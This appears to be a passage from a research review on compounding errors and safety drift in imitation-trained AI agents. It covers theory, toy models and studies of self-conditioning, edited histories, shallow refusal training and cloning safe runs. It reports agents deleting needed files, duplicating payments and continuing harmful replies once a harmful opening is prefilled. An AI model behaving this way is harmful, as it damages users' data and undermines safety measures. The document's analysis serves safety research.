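Some tasks are this bad. In Ross and Bagnell's example, a learner that makes all its mistakes at the first step and can never undo them has a cost of $(1-\epsilon T)J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$. With $T=50$ and $\epsilon=0.1\%$, it goes wrong at the start of 5% of runs. Each of those runs has a cost of 50, so the average cost is 2.5, compared with 0.05 if every mistake spoiled only one step. An agent would behave like this learner if it sometimes opened last year's folder at step 1 and then tidied it to the end without checking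 the year.

A mistake can also last a long time without being permanent. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a model learns to predict each output in a sequence from the correct previous output, but in use must rely on its own. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

The same formula describes a model that should repeat its last yes-or-no answer but flips it with probability $\epsilon$. After one flip, its answers stay wrong until it flips again. With the same $T$ and $\epsilon$, the model gives about 1.2 wrong answers per run, compared with 0.05 if somebody corrects its input after every step.

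$T^2\epsilon$ is an upper limit, not a forecast. A run's total cost can't exceed $T$, so the bound is uninformative once $\epsilon T$ reaches 1, as it does with a 2% error rate over 50 steps.

### A two-state example

A toy model with invented numbers shows how much an agent's scores on fixed histories can differ from its results in free runs. At each step, the agent has a 0.1% chance of acting unsafely if it is on the demonstrated path and a 5% chance if it is off it. It starts on the path, and after each safe step there, it has a 2% chance of leaving. A run lasts 50 steps and counts as harmful if it includes any unsafe act.

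A fixed-history test puts the agent back on the path before every step, so it only ever measures the 0.1%. The predicted share of harmful runs is

$$1 - 0.999^{50} = 4.9\%$$

In a free-running rollout with no way back, the agent can avoid harm in two ways. It can stay on the path and act safely for all 50 steps:

$$(0.999 \times 0.98)^{50} = 0.346$$

Or it can leave after some step $k$ and then get through the remaining $50-k$ steps at the higher hazard:

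$$\sum_{k=1}^{50} (0.999\times 0.98)^{k-1}\,(0.999\times 0.02)\;0.95^{\,50-k} = 0.186$$

Together, these make up 53.2% of runs. The other 46.8% do harm, which is nearly ten times what the fixed-history test predicts.

Now suppose that after each safe step off the path, the agent has a 50% chance of returning. Let $p_t$ be the probability that it has done no harm by the end of step $t$ and is on the path, and let $q_t$ be the same for an agent off the path. At the start $p_0=1$ and $q_0=0$, and each step updates them as follows:

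$$p_t = 0.999\times0.98\;p_{t-1} + 0.95\times0.5\;q_{t-1}$$

$$q_t = 0.999\times0.02\;p_{t-1} + 0.95\times0.5\;q_{t-1}$$

After 50 steps, $p_{50}+q_{50}=0.872$, so the agent does harm in 12.8% of runs. As a rough check, the agent leaves the path about 0.9 times in an average run, and each time it has a 9.5% chance of doing harm before it returns. These departures account for 8 to 9 of the 12.8 percentage points, and harm done on the path accounts for the rest.

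| Chance of returning after each safe step off the path | Runs with harm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12.8% |
| 10% | 27.5% |
| None | 46.8% |

The model also reproduces the growth with the square of run length, at least in short runs. When the agent cannot recover from an error, harm exceeds the fixed-history prediction by 0.9 percentage points in a 5-step run and 3.6 points in a 10-step run, so doubling the length quadruples the excess. Growth slows in longer runs because a run can only become harmful once.

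A tester cannot tell from the share of runs with harm whether errors compounded. An agent with a constant hazard of 1.25% per step would also do harm in about 47% of 50-step runs. In the example, the hazard among runs still free of harm rises from 0.1% at step 1 to 0.8% at step 10 and 1.8% at step 50. A tester who records harm step by step could see this rise, but a task whose later steps are more dangerous would also produce one.

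The result depends heavily on the 5% hazard off the path. Self-conditioning, a model's tendency to err more when its context contains its own errors, is one reason to expect a higher hazard there than on the path. But an agent could also become more cautious in a strange situation. If it always stopped and asked somebody once it had left the path, its hazard there would be zero, and only 3.1% of runs would do harm, which is less than the fixed-history test predicts.

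### Whether the agent can recover

Ross and colleagues prove another bound, which shows what recovery is worth:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate on the states it visits itself, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after. The proof starts with a run in which the expert takes every step, and then the learner takes over one step at a time. Each handover adds at most $u$ times the probability that the learner and expert choose different actions at that step, so the $T$ handovers together add at most $uT\epsilon$.

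If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the run. If nobody can repair the damage, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of the run's length. The bound also requires a low error rate on the learner's own states, which clean demonstrations don't measure. Ross and colleagues designed the training method DAgger to achieve this low error rate by having the expert label states that the learner has reached.

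An expert's ability to recover doesn't help an agent that must continue alone. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a version of the bound that fits this case better. If the learner's further cost is at most $B$ when it continues on its own from any point, then its extra cost is at most $B$ times the expected number of mistakes on the expert's states, or $BT\epsilon$ in the notation used here.

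This version contains the fixed-history error rate, so a good fixed-history score predicts good rollouts when $B$ is small. But the score doesn't measure $B$. To estimate $B$, a tester has to start the agent from bad states and let it continue, as *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* did with its desktop agents. Those agents recovered poorly even after training on examples of recovery, so assuming a small $B$ for agents trained only on clean runs would be optimistic.

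### When longer runs need not be worse

The bound $T^2\epsilon$ treats the error rate as given. In practice the error rate depends on training, and a longer demonstration also contains more steps to learn from. In 2024, Foster and colleagues proved that cloning with the log loss, the loss used in SFT, can avoid any penalty for length. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result:

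$$D^2 \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

$D$ is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much the distribution of the learner's runs differs from that of the expert's and is zero when the two match. $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner could end up with, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The formula does not include the length of the run.

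Whatever score between 0 and 1 a tester gives each whole run, the learner's average is at most $D$ below the expert's. If harmless runs score 1 and harmful runs score 0, the learner's share of harmful runs is therefore at most $D$ above the expert's, however long the runs are.

This does not contradict the earlier theorem. The log losses for all the steps of a demonstration add up to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model would produce the demonstrator's whole sequence of actions, so minimizing the sum fits the model to complete runs. With enough demonstrations, mistakes anywhere in a run become rare, so the error rate per step must be lower in longer runs. The theorem is a good argument against the claim that behavior cloning must fail over long tasks.

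But the theorem's conditions are demanding. Training has to find the policy that best fits the demonstrations, and there have to be enough demonstrations for the number of policies the model could represent. If every parameter setting counts as a separate policy, the log of that number, $\ln|\Pi|$, is about 44 billion for a model with 4 billion 16-bit parameters, so the theorem would guarantee nothing with the 18,749 examples in the *AgentAlign* data. Fine-tuning surely explores only a tiny part of that range, but a developer can't use the theorem to work out how small that part is.

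The demonstrations must also be an unselected sample of what happens when the expert acts in the environment. Curation can break this condition. For example, a demonstrator might delete duplicate files without checking whether a colleague has them open, which does harm in one run out of twenty. If the curator discards the harmful runs, the remaining demonstrations show the same careless habit but none of the harm. An agent that copies the habit perfectly will still do harm in one run out of twenty, without any drift or compounding.

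The learner must also be able to represent the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues focus on learners that can't, a problem they call misspecification. It can arise when a small model imitates a large one, or when the expert has information that the learner lacks. Both situations seem common among agents in this field, because developers often train small models on the runs of larger ones, and a curator who rewinds failed attempts uses knowledge of the outcome that the agent won't have.

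When the learner is misspecified, meaning that none of its available policies matches the expert exactly, its error can again grow with the length of the run. If the best available policy has a squared distance of $d$ from the expert, then over a run of $T$ steps the policy that minimizes the log loss can have a squared distance of order $Td$, up to a fixed maximum.

Suppose two models each imitate an expert over 1,000 runs of 50 steps. The first makes no mistakes in 999 runs and is wrong at every step of the other. The second makes one mistake in each of 50 runs. Both make 50 mistakes in 50,000 steps, so a loss that weighs every mistake equally is the same for both. But if any mistake ruins a run, the first model ruins one run and the second ruins 50, a ratio equal to the number of steps in a run.

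Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every training objective that adds up losses step by step has this weakness in the worst case, including those used by methods that query an expert during training. Their adjustments to the log loss can keep the penalty to roughly a factor of $T$, while the ordinary log loss may do much worse. A statistical method that compares whole distributions of runs would avoid the growth altogether, but it takes too much computation to be practical. For one simple family of models, they show that no efficient algorithm can remove most of the penalty, assuming a standard cryptographic problem is as hard as cryptographers believe.

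These worst-case results imply that a low error rate per step, even on a very large fixed-history test, does not establish how the errors are spread over runs. They do not measure how badly misspecified any actual agent is.

### Actions that the learner can't match exactly

The results on run length change again when the learner controls something continuous, such as a steering angle. A model that picks from a list of tools can match the expert's choice exactly, but a model that outputs an angle will almost always be slightly off. If any deviation counts as a mistake, almost every step is a mistake, so bounds based on the rate of exact agreement are useless.

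Simchowitz and colleagues show that small deviations can grow exponentially with the length of the run. In the tasks they construct, the learner's error in its own runs of $T$ steps is at least of order $1.05^T$ times the error that good training can achieve on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 11 for 50 steps and more than 17,000 for 200.

Surprisingly, the systems in this proof are stable, meaning the effect of a disturbance dies away quickly if the controller does nothing. But two different systems could have produced the demonstrations, and the expert's way of controlling one would destabilize the other. The learner has too little data to tell which system it faces. In a simulation of such a task, both no control and random control eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

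The exponential result applies to learners whose actions vary smoothly with the current state and contain at most a fixed amount of random noise. Learners that commit to several actions at a time can avoid exponential error growth, and so can some that choose randomly among distinct options. But if the system is unstable, no method that learns only from watching the expert can avoid it in the worst case.

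Language-model agents choose from a finite set of tokens, even when they write out the coordinates of a mouse click. In theory, errors in such discrete choices grow at most polynomially over a run, like the quadratic growth in Ross and Bagnell's theorem. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that rounding a continuous action to a discrete one leaves an error that can also compound. But the exponential result is probably the wrong model for an agent that edits files or sends email.

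Another of their theorems may be more relevant to curation. If the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible states, simple cloning keeps compounding errors under control, even in systems that would be unstable without the expert. They prove this only for smooth physical systems. If something similar holds for agents that use tools, a safety filter that discards every run that strayed could make compounding harder to control, because it leaves the demonstrations less spread out.

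### Rollouts that swing while the loss stays flat

In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) looked for compounding errors in a setting where imitation should have been easy. They cloned an expert controller for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, from 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. The learner used the same class of neural network as the expert, so it could represent the expert's behavior, and both the expert and the simulation were deterministic.

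The loss on held-out demonstrations fell smoothly during training, but performance in the agent's own runs varied widely, even between versions one update apart. The swings persisted with fresh demonstrations at every training step, so a shortage of data can't have been the cause. Block and colleagues attribute them to the random noise from training on small batches of examples. The noise barely changes any single action, but a slight change can make a walking agent fall if it is already close to losing its balance.

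Larger batches and a falling learning rate both reduced the swings but slowed training. Averaging the model's parameters over its recent updates worked much better and added almost no computation. This fits the explanation that noise in the updates causes the swings, since averaging cancels noise without adding any information about how to recover from errors.

The experiment shows that a learner can fail even when it can represent the expert and has plenty of data. Training never settles exactly on the best fit, and the demonstrations can't be used to tell which of the nearby versions will fall over. The swings were milder for some other simulated bodies, including a more complex humanoid, so the severity depends on the task.

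A smaller test used language models with 270 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Versions a few training updates apart continued the same opening differently. In some continuations a boy and his dog fought over a ball, and in others they shared it. Block and colleagues measured how much the stories differed, not whether they got worse, so the test makes it plausible but does not show that neighboring versions of an agent differ in how safely they act. A developer could easily check this by running several neighboring versions on the same tasks before trusting the safety score of one.

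### Harm that the agent can't undo

Most of this theory adds up the performance lost at each step. If a walker stumbles for five steps and then regains its balance, it has lost five steps of good performance. But a single leak or permanent deletion makes the whole run harmful, and Kang and colleagues score it that way.

If harm is counted once per run, the total cost of a run is at most 1, so $B$ is 1 and the extra share of harmful runs is at most $T\epsilon$, with no squared term. However, $\epsilon$ has to include every departure from the expert's behavior, even those that a safety judge would pass. In the two-state example, 65% of runs contain either an unsafe act on the path or a departure from it, which is an upper limit on the 46.8% that do harm when there is no return to the path. The 4.9% from the safety score is not an upper limit, because that score ignores the 2% chance of leaving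 the path. Testers could use the same test to report both how often an agent's proposed action departs from the demonstration and how often it is unsafe.

Recovery helps less when harm is permanent, because the agent has to recover before it does the harm. An agent with a 50% chance of returning to the path after each safe step spends only about two steps off it on each departure, yet it does harm in more than twice as many runs as the fixed-history test predicts. If it keeps behaving the same way after doing harm, a tester who checks only how the runs end will find it on the path 96% of the time, even though it has done lasting damage in 12.8% of the runs.

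Errors don't need to compound if the departure from the demonstrated path itself does the permanent harm. For example, an agent might delete the wrong file while it is still on that path. Scoring the agent on fixed histories can catch this mistake, and the chance of making it at some point in a run adds up like any risk that is the same at every step.

Whether a mistake is permanent often depends more on the environment than on the agent. If the shared folder keeps deleted files for thirty days, somebody can still restore a spreadsheet the agent deleted by mistake; otherwise, the deletion does harm. An email to the wrong person is usually permanent either way. An agent that makes the same mistakes at the same rate in two offices can therefore cause harm in very different shares of its runs, even though it would get the same score on a fixed-history test in both.

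## What unfamiliar states do to an agent's behavior

In the two-state example, the agent's hazard was fifty times as high off the demonstrated path as on it. Researchers have suggested that real agents might behave worse there because they repeat the errors in their own history, because training never showed them how to recover, or because they mistake their own actions for evidence about the task. But there is also good evidence that agents can become safer as a session goes on.

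### Errors in the agent's own history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make more mistakes after seeing their earlier ones. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, it receives a word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

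All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, it would have completed 86% of such runs. The models also did worse on later turns. Wrong totals carried over from earlier turns can't explain this, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

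Accuracy may fall in later turns because the history is longer or because it contains errors. To separate these effects, the researchers wrote the model's earlier answers themselves and chose what share of them were wrong. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is an effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, which is self-conditioning.

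Larger models handled long histories better than smaller ones did, but they were no better at handling errors in those histories. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but became less accurate when the history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because larger models are better at finding the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more mistakes.

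At turn 100, Qwen3 models trained to reason at length were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. Their training may have taught them to favor correct answers over likely ones. The software also deletes their earlier reasoning, which may help them treat each turn independently. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not stop earlier wrong answers from lowering their accuracy. Since many current agents reason before they act, results from models that answer immediately may not apply to them.

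Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns also helped, and the improvement grew as the history got shorter. But in this task the model needs only the latest total. An agent tidying a shared folder can't safely forget that it moved the whole folder into the archive at step 4.

The experiment measures accuracy rather than safety, and a model that adds badly after seeing bad sums may be no more likely to leak a password. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resemble self-conditioning. This makes the effect plausible in real agents, but reading failed runs cannot show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

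A mistake can also persist without making new ones more likely. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process and number 400 records without thinking first. The model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by ten, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the exact count preceded each message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

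By the scoring rule that Sinha and colleagues used, the model in Serval's test made no further mistakes, since it always added one to its previous number. For safety, the persistence of the first mistake may matter more than the number of mistakes. An agent that picks the wrong folder once and then works through it carefully makes one mistake, but it may delete dozens of files that people need.

Serval's task also shows that a rising hazard can have other causes. The model had to flag records it had already seen, and its hazard for flagging errors rose from 0.2% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second, while its counting stayed perfect. Part of the increase came from repeats of records that had appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, which can only occur late in a run.

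Agents often recover from their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined later errors in runs where the agent had already recovered from one. The agents recovered from 56.8% of these later errors, and from 76.0% of those that were the same type as the earlier error. A corrected mistake may therefore help an agent by leaving an example of recovery in its history. But the agents that recovered once may simply have been more capable or had easier tasks.

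### When the record and the environment disagree

In the running-total task, the history is the whole state. An agent's mistakes usually change the environment too, and those changes remain even if somebody removes the mistakes from the history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied the history and the environment separately in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They took 319 saved runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid. They edited the history, left the grid unchanged, and had another model continue. They then checked up to three entries that still needed correct values.

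With the original history, the new model got 50% of these entries right. Adding a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised this to 66%, while a note of the same length with no useful content left it at 51%. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show that the agent had entered the correct value, although the grid still held the wrong one, the model got 44% right.

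If the model were simply copying from its history, we would expect the opposite, since the rewritten history shows the right value instead of the wrong one. The model may have skipped an entry that the history marked as done, but that would explain at most part of the loss, because most of it came from entries the rewritten history did not mention.

Pakhomov and colleagues also varied the environment. They stopped agents just after a change to a database, kept or undid the change, and made the record show either success or failure. When the change was undone, agents completed 28% of tasks after a false record of success and 45% after a true record of failure. When the change was kept, they completed 49% after a true record of success and 38% after a false record of failure.

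False reports of failure also led to duplicate database entries. In tasks where the change had added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. If the row were a payment, the agent would have paid twice. But the failure message also included the claim that no data had changed, and this wording may account for part of the difference. The main results measure task success, and most of the histories came from a different model than the one that continued them.

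Deleting errors from an agent's history can help with arithmetic but hurt in office work, where the effects of a mistake remain in the files. Suppose an agent moves a whole folder to the archive by mistake, and the software shortens its history to "moved finished reports to the archive". The agent then can't tell why the archive is full of apparent duplicates. It would do better with a note that it moved the whole folder and that the files marked "(1)" are the ones in use.

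### Recovery that training never showed

The loss in supervised fine-tuning rewards recovery only if some demonstration contains one. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, described a similar gap within single replies. They argued that training a chat model to refuse harmful requests mainly changes the first few tokens of its replies. If $x$ is a harmful request, $h$ a harmful reply, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ the rest, then

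$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring the probability of a complete harmful reply close to zero by lowering only the probability that the model begins one. The model would still finish such a reply if given the beginning.

Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The same model without safety training answered 69% of these requests harmfully, but only 2% to 16% when the researchers started its reply with a refusal phrase, depending on the phrase. Much of the safety-trained model's apparent safety therefore depended on how its replies began. When a reply began harmfully, even the safety-trained model continued it more than half the time.

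Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write demonstrations do not naturally write a reply that begins by helping with a crime and then refuses. Reinforcement learning doesn't easily supply such examples, because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal seldom produces a bad opening to learn from. Filtered trajectories lack much the same kind of example.

Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples, many of which begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. Further training on these and ordinary examples reduced how often the model continued harmful openings, from 42–57% of cases to 3–5%. The model lost little general usefulness and became more resistant to two other kinds of attack.

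Later work by Lyu, Cai and colleagues, *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), explains why the training has such an uneven effect. Once a refusal has begun, even a model without safety training can easily predict the rest, so the loss on those later tokens is already small and training changes little there. Lyu and colleagues prove this for models that give each later token a probability close to one. The models they measured gave the next token a probability of only about one half, so the proof describes an extreme version of the effect. They recommend training models to return to a refusal from any point in a reply.

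Safety training can affect later parts of a reply than it did in the models Qi and colleagues studied. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO, including at positions 20 to 100 of a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity still distinguishes harmful content deep into a reply, most clearly when the researchers insert the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A model may therefore continue a harmful reply even when its internal activity distinguishes the content as harmful.

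It is uncertain how far this applies to agents. An agent starts a new reply at every step, so it gets repeated chances to refuse, but its earlier actions stay in the history. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* that search agents' refusals weaken when they come after an action. These agents had been trained with reinforcement learning for search, and refusals weakened less in the same models without that training. An earlier action may therefore have little effect by itself, and more after training that rewards continuing.

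Developers can also directly train agents to decide when to stop. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trained agents to plan, check the plan for safety, and then either act or refuse. This cut harmful behavior by up to 50% and preserved or improved performance on harmless tasks. The method also trains on comparisons between whole runs, so these results don't isolate the effect of the safety check.

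### Actions mistaken for evidence

An imitator can also go wrong because the demonstrator knew something the imitator doesn't. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) give the example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on recordings of the demonstrator correctly learns that if the demonstrator opens box 1, the prize is in box 1.

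Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random. It then makes the same inference as before and predicts with certainty that the prize is in the box it picked, although a random choice is no evidence of the prize's location.

Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what the model observes afterwards. If the demonstrator acted, the model should update its beliefs by

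$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

If the model itself acted without knowing $\theta$, the correct update is

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The term $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action the model chose itself. The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ drops out because the hidden fact did not influence the choice. The model can still learn from what happens after its action, but not from having chosen it.

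The same mistake could raise an agent's hazard. Suppose the demonstrators in the folder task had asked colleagues which files were obsolete, but the recordings omit those conversations. Each batch of files is equally likely to be all obsolete or all in use. A demonstrator deletes each file with 90% probability if the batch is obsolete and 10% probability if it is in use.

Seeing a demonstrator delete a file changes the odds that the batch is obsolete from 1:1 to 9:1. An agent that deletes a file on a guess, and then reads its own action the same way, also arrives at 9:1. It now notices a recent edit, which is four times as likely if the files are in use. The correct odds are 1:4, but the agent's are 9:4. If it imitates the demonstrator on that basis, it deletes the next file with a probability of 65%, compared with 26% if it had ignored its own choice. (It would still be better to ask somebody.)

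A fixed-history test can't detect this mistake. In a demonstrated history, the demonstrator made the earlier deletions, so they are good evidence and the agent's inference from them is correct. An agent could match the demonstrations perfectly and still act unsafely in its own runs, however many demonstrations it had trained on.

The problem disappears if the learner can see everything the demonstrator knew or infer it from what it observes. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by recording the demonstrator's private information. Ortega and colleagues make a mathematical argument and do not measure how often language-model agents make this error.

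This explanation also doesn't obviously account for self-conditioning in the running-total task, where the model is given the whole dictionary. The hidden fact in that task would have to be about the writer. A history full of mistakes suggests a careless writer, and the model may continue as such a writer would.

### Longer sessions that made agents safer

Sun and colleagues gave SODA's 400 harmful requests to seven open models and found that every model was safer after 20 ordinary tasks than at the start of a session. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that safety declines over a session. Llama-3.1-8B's safety rate rose from 5.7% to 38.8% after a single task and to 57.8% after 20. The safest model, Gemma 4 26B, rose from 82.9% to 91.8%.

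Completing 20 tasks also raised safety by an average of 23 points on AgentHarm and 8 points on AgentSafetyBench. The agents' average success on ordinary tool-use tests hardly changed, so they had not simply lost the ability to do harm. Telling the agents to prioritize safety raised their safety scores at the start of a session, but most still scored clearly higher later in the session.

To find out what made the difference, Sun and colleagues replaced parts of the 20 earlier exchanges before presenting the harmful request.

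| Earlier requests | Earlier replies | Safe, average of seven models | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 47.2% | 5.7% | 23.6% |
| Ordinary tasks | Agent's own | 72.2% | 57.8% | 61.9% |
| Ordinary tasks | Short agreement | 81.3% | 90.5% | 85.8% |
| Ordinary tasks | Random text | 84.5% | 91.7% | 79.7% |
| Ordinary tasks | Empty | 71.4% | 49.9% | 75.3% |
| Random text | Agent's own | 63.6% | 60.5% | 26.2% |
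| Empty | Agent's own | 61.9% | 42.0% | 48.9% |
| Random text | Random text | 62.1% | 70.4% | 36.4% |
| Empty | Empty | 53.9% | 22.0% | 56.7% |

Removing the agent's replies hardly changed the average, but removing the requests lowered it by about ten points, so the replies seem to matter less. Sun and colleagues suspect that ordinary tasks put the model into the role of a careful agent. This may be true for some models, but Qwen3.5-9B was safer when random text replaced both the requests and the replies (77%) than after real work (67%).

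Replies that the agent did not write produced some of the highest safety scores but reduced its skill. When short agreements replaced its own replies, Llama-3.1-8B's success on API-Bank fell from 79% to 50%. Sun and colleagues think the model learned from the history to answer in words and stop calling tools. As with the *AgentAlign* data, part of the gain in safety probably comes from this loss of skill.

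These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that agents generally become less safe as their history grows. They are less informative about off-path states, because the researchers never varied how many mistakes the agents had made. The earlier tasks were also separate from the dangerous one, which came as a new request. In the jumbled archive, the agent's own earlier move creates the danger, and the harmful deletion looks like the next step of an ordinary task. Training can also change the pattern, as it did for the model fine-tuned on the *AgentAlign* data, which became less safe after a few tasks.

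### Histories that someone else wrote

Some experiments give a model a researcher-written history of harmful actions. In *History Anchors* (2026), Rodríguez Salgado presents 100 short scenarios in which the agent has supposedly already taken three harmful actions, such as buying a leaked exam and studying from it. The model then chooses its next action from two safe and two harmful options. Under a neutral prompt, with thinking switched off where possible, four of the strongest models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never chose a harmful action. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a harmful action in 76% of scenarios, though this fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado shuffled the options.

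Some models, then, can have three harmful actions in their history and still not take a harmful action next. This depends on the prompt, since some instructions made the same models far more likely to continue the harmful course. The harm in these scenarios is also obvious, while an agent partway through a task it has botched may see nothing wrong with what it has done.

A history of good behavior written by someone else can also make an agent less safe. Sun and colleagues filled the history with harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal. After 20 such exchanges, the models were 90% to 99% safe on SODA. On AgentHarm, however, Qwen3-30B's safety fell from 63% to 22% and Gemma 4 4B's from 74% to 64%, while the other five models became safer. Simply continuing the behavior in the history doesn't explain the two drops, because it should have made all seven models refuse more. Sun and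 colleagues think the unfamiliar refusals confused the two models, but they did not test this.

Length, errors and authorship can each change an agent's behavior, so researchers need to vary them separately. They can measure the effect of length by comparing error-free histories of different lengths, and the effect of errors by comparing equally long histories with and without mistakes. Authorship is harder to isolate because the model receives only text, and identical histories have the same effect whoever wrote them. Authorship can therefore matter only when the history contains something the model would have been unlikely to write.

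This makes it hard to isolate the effect of errors in experiments. Mistakes inserted by a researcher may also introduce text that is unfamiliar to the model. The agent makes more mistakes of its own in harder tasks, where later steps may be riskier anyway.

Restarting the agent many times from the same saved state avoids both problems. In the folder task, the agent might move the whole folder at step 4 in some runs and only the finished reports in others. The agent would have written both histories, and the task and the first three steps would be the same. If the agent made more harmful deletions after moving the whole folder, that move would be the likely cause. The researcher could then change only the record of the mistake or only the jumbled archive, as Pakhomov and colleagues did, to find out which one caused the harm.

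## Evidence from robots, simulated control and driving

Studies of language-model agents rarely compare the safety of the training data with the safety of the trained agent's own runs. Researchers in simulated robotics and driving can often make this comparison because a simulator records every collision and rule violation. Their experiments suggest that training a policy to imitate safe runs usually makes it much safer, but that neither safe training data nor accurate predictions on recorded data guarantee safe behavior.

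### Cloning only the safe runs

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) used fifteen simulated control tasks from DSRL, a public collection of recorded runs. In five tasks, a simulated body such as a swimmer or a two-legged walker must move without exceeding a speed limit. In the other ten, a simple robot or car must navigate while avoiding hazards. Each violation adds to a run's penalty, and a run counts as safe if its total penalty is at most 20 in the speed-limited tasks or 25 in the navigation tasks. Depending on the task, 9% to 52% of the recorded runs are safe by this standard.

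For each task, Haroon and Fleming cloned one policy from all the recorded runs and another from only the safe ones. The policies cloned from all runs kept their average cost within budget on two tasks. Those cloned from safe runs did so on twelve, but exceeded the budget on Swimmer, PointButton2 and PointCircle2. The table shows results for these three tasks and four of the others, with 95% intervals. The last column shows results for policies cloned from safe clips instead of whole runs.

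| Task | Budget | All runs | Safe runs | Safe clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 20 | 92 | 37 ± 31 | 27 |
| PointButton2 | 25 | 67 | 33 ± 3 | 73 |
| PointCircle2 | 25 | 159 | 44 ± 21 | 163 |
| Hopper | 20 | 131 | 18 ± 14 | 15 |
| CarButton1 | 25 | 43 | 22 ± 3 | 80 |
| Ant | 20 | 175 | 6 ± 4 | 26 |
| PointCircle1 | 25 | 156 | 5 ± 4 | 180 |

So cloning safe data usually worked, and it at least halved the cost even on the three tasks where it failed. The exact count of twelve successes is less certain, because each figure for safe runs averages five training runs and some of the intervals include the budget. This is true of two successes, Hopper and CarButton1, and two failures, Swimmer and PointCircle2. The third failure, PointButton2, is clearly over budget.

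A policy can also stay within budget on average but exceed it in many individual runs. Pooling the fifteen tasks, Haroon and Fleming put the chance that a single run exceeds its budget at 24% for policies cloned from safe runs and 63% for policies cloned from all runs. None of the safe demonstrations exceeded the budget, so the policies cloned from them were less safe than their training data.

Haroon and Fleming give two reasons why policies cloned from safe runs exceed the cost limit. A run with a cost of 24 counts as safe when the limit is 25, so a policy that imitates many such runs needs only a small error to go over. Where the excess is large, as on Swimmer, they attribute it to errors in the cloning itself. Some reckless runs may also have stayed within the limit by luck, as when a demonstrator deletes files without checking and happens to do no harm. The study doesn't record where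 each run went wrong, so we can't tell how much of the 24% comes from drift.

### A guarantee for the data, not the policy

Labeling every run is expensive, so Haroon and Fleming also developed a cheaper filter. A network learns from comparisons of short clips which situations look safer, scores every run, and keeps the runs with the best scores. The researchers then label 200 randomly chosen runs as within or over budget, and use those that fall in the selection to test its quality. If the selection holds $N$ runs, and $k$ of the $m$ labeled runs in it are over budget, they calculate

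$$p = \Pr\left(\text{at most } k \text{ of } m \text{ over budget} \;\middle|\; \lfloor 0.25N \rfloor + 1 \text{ of } N \text{ over budget}\right)$$

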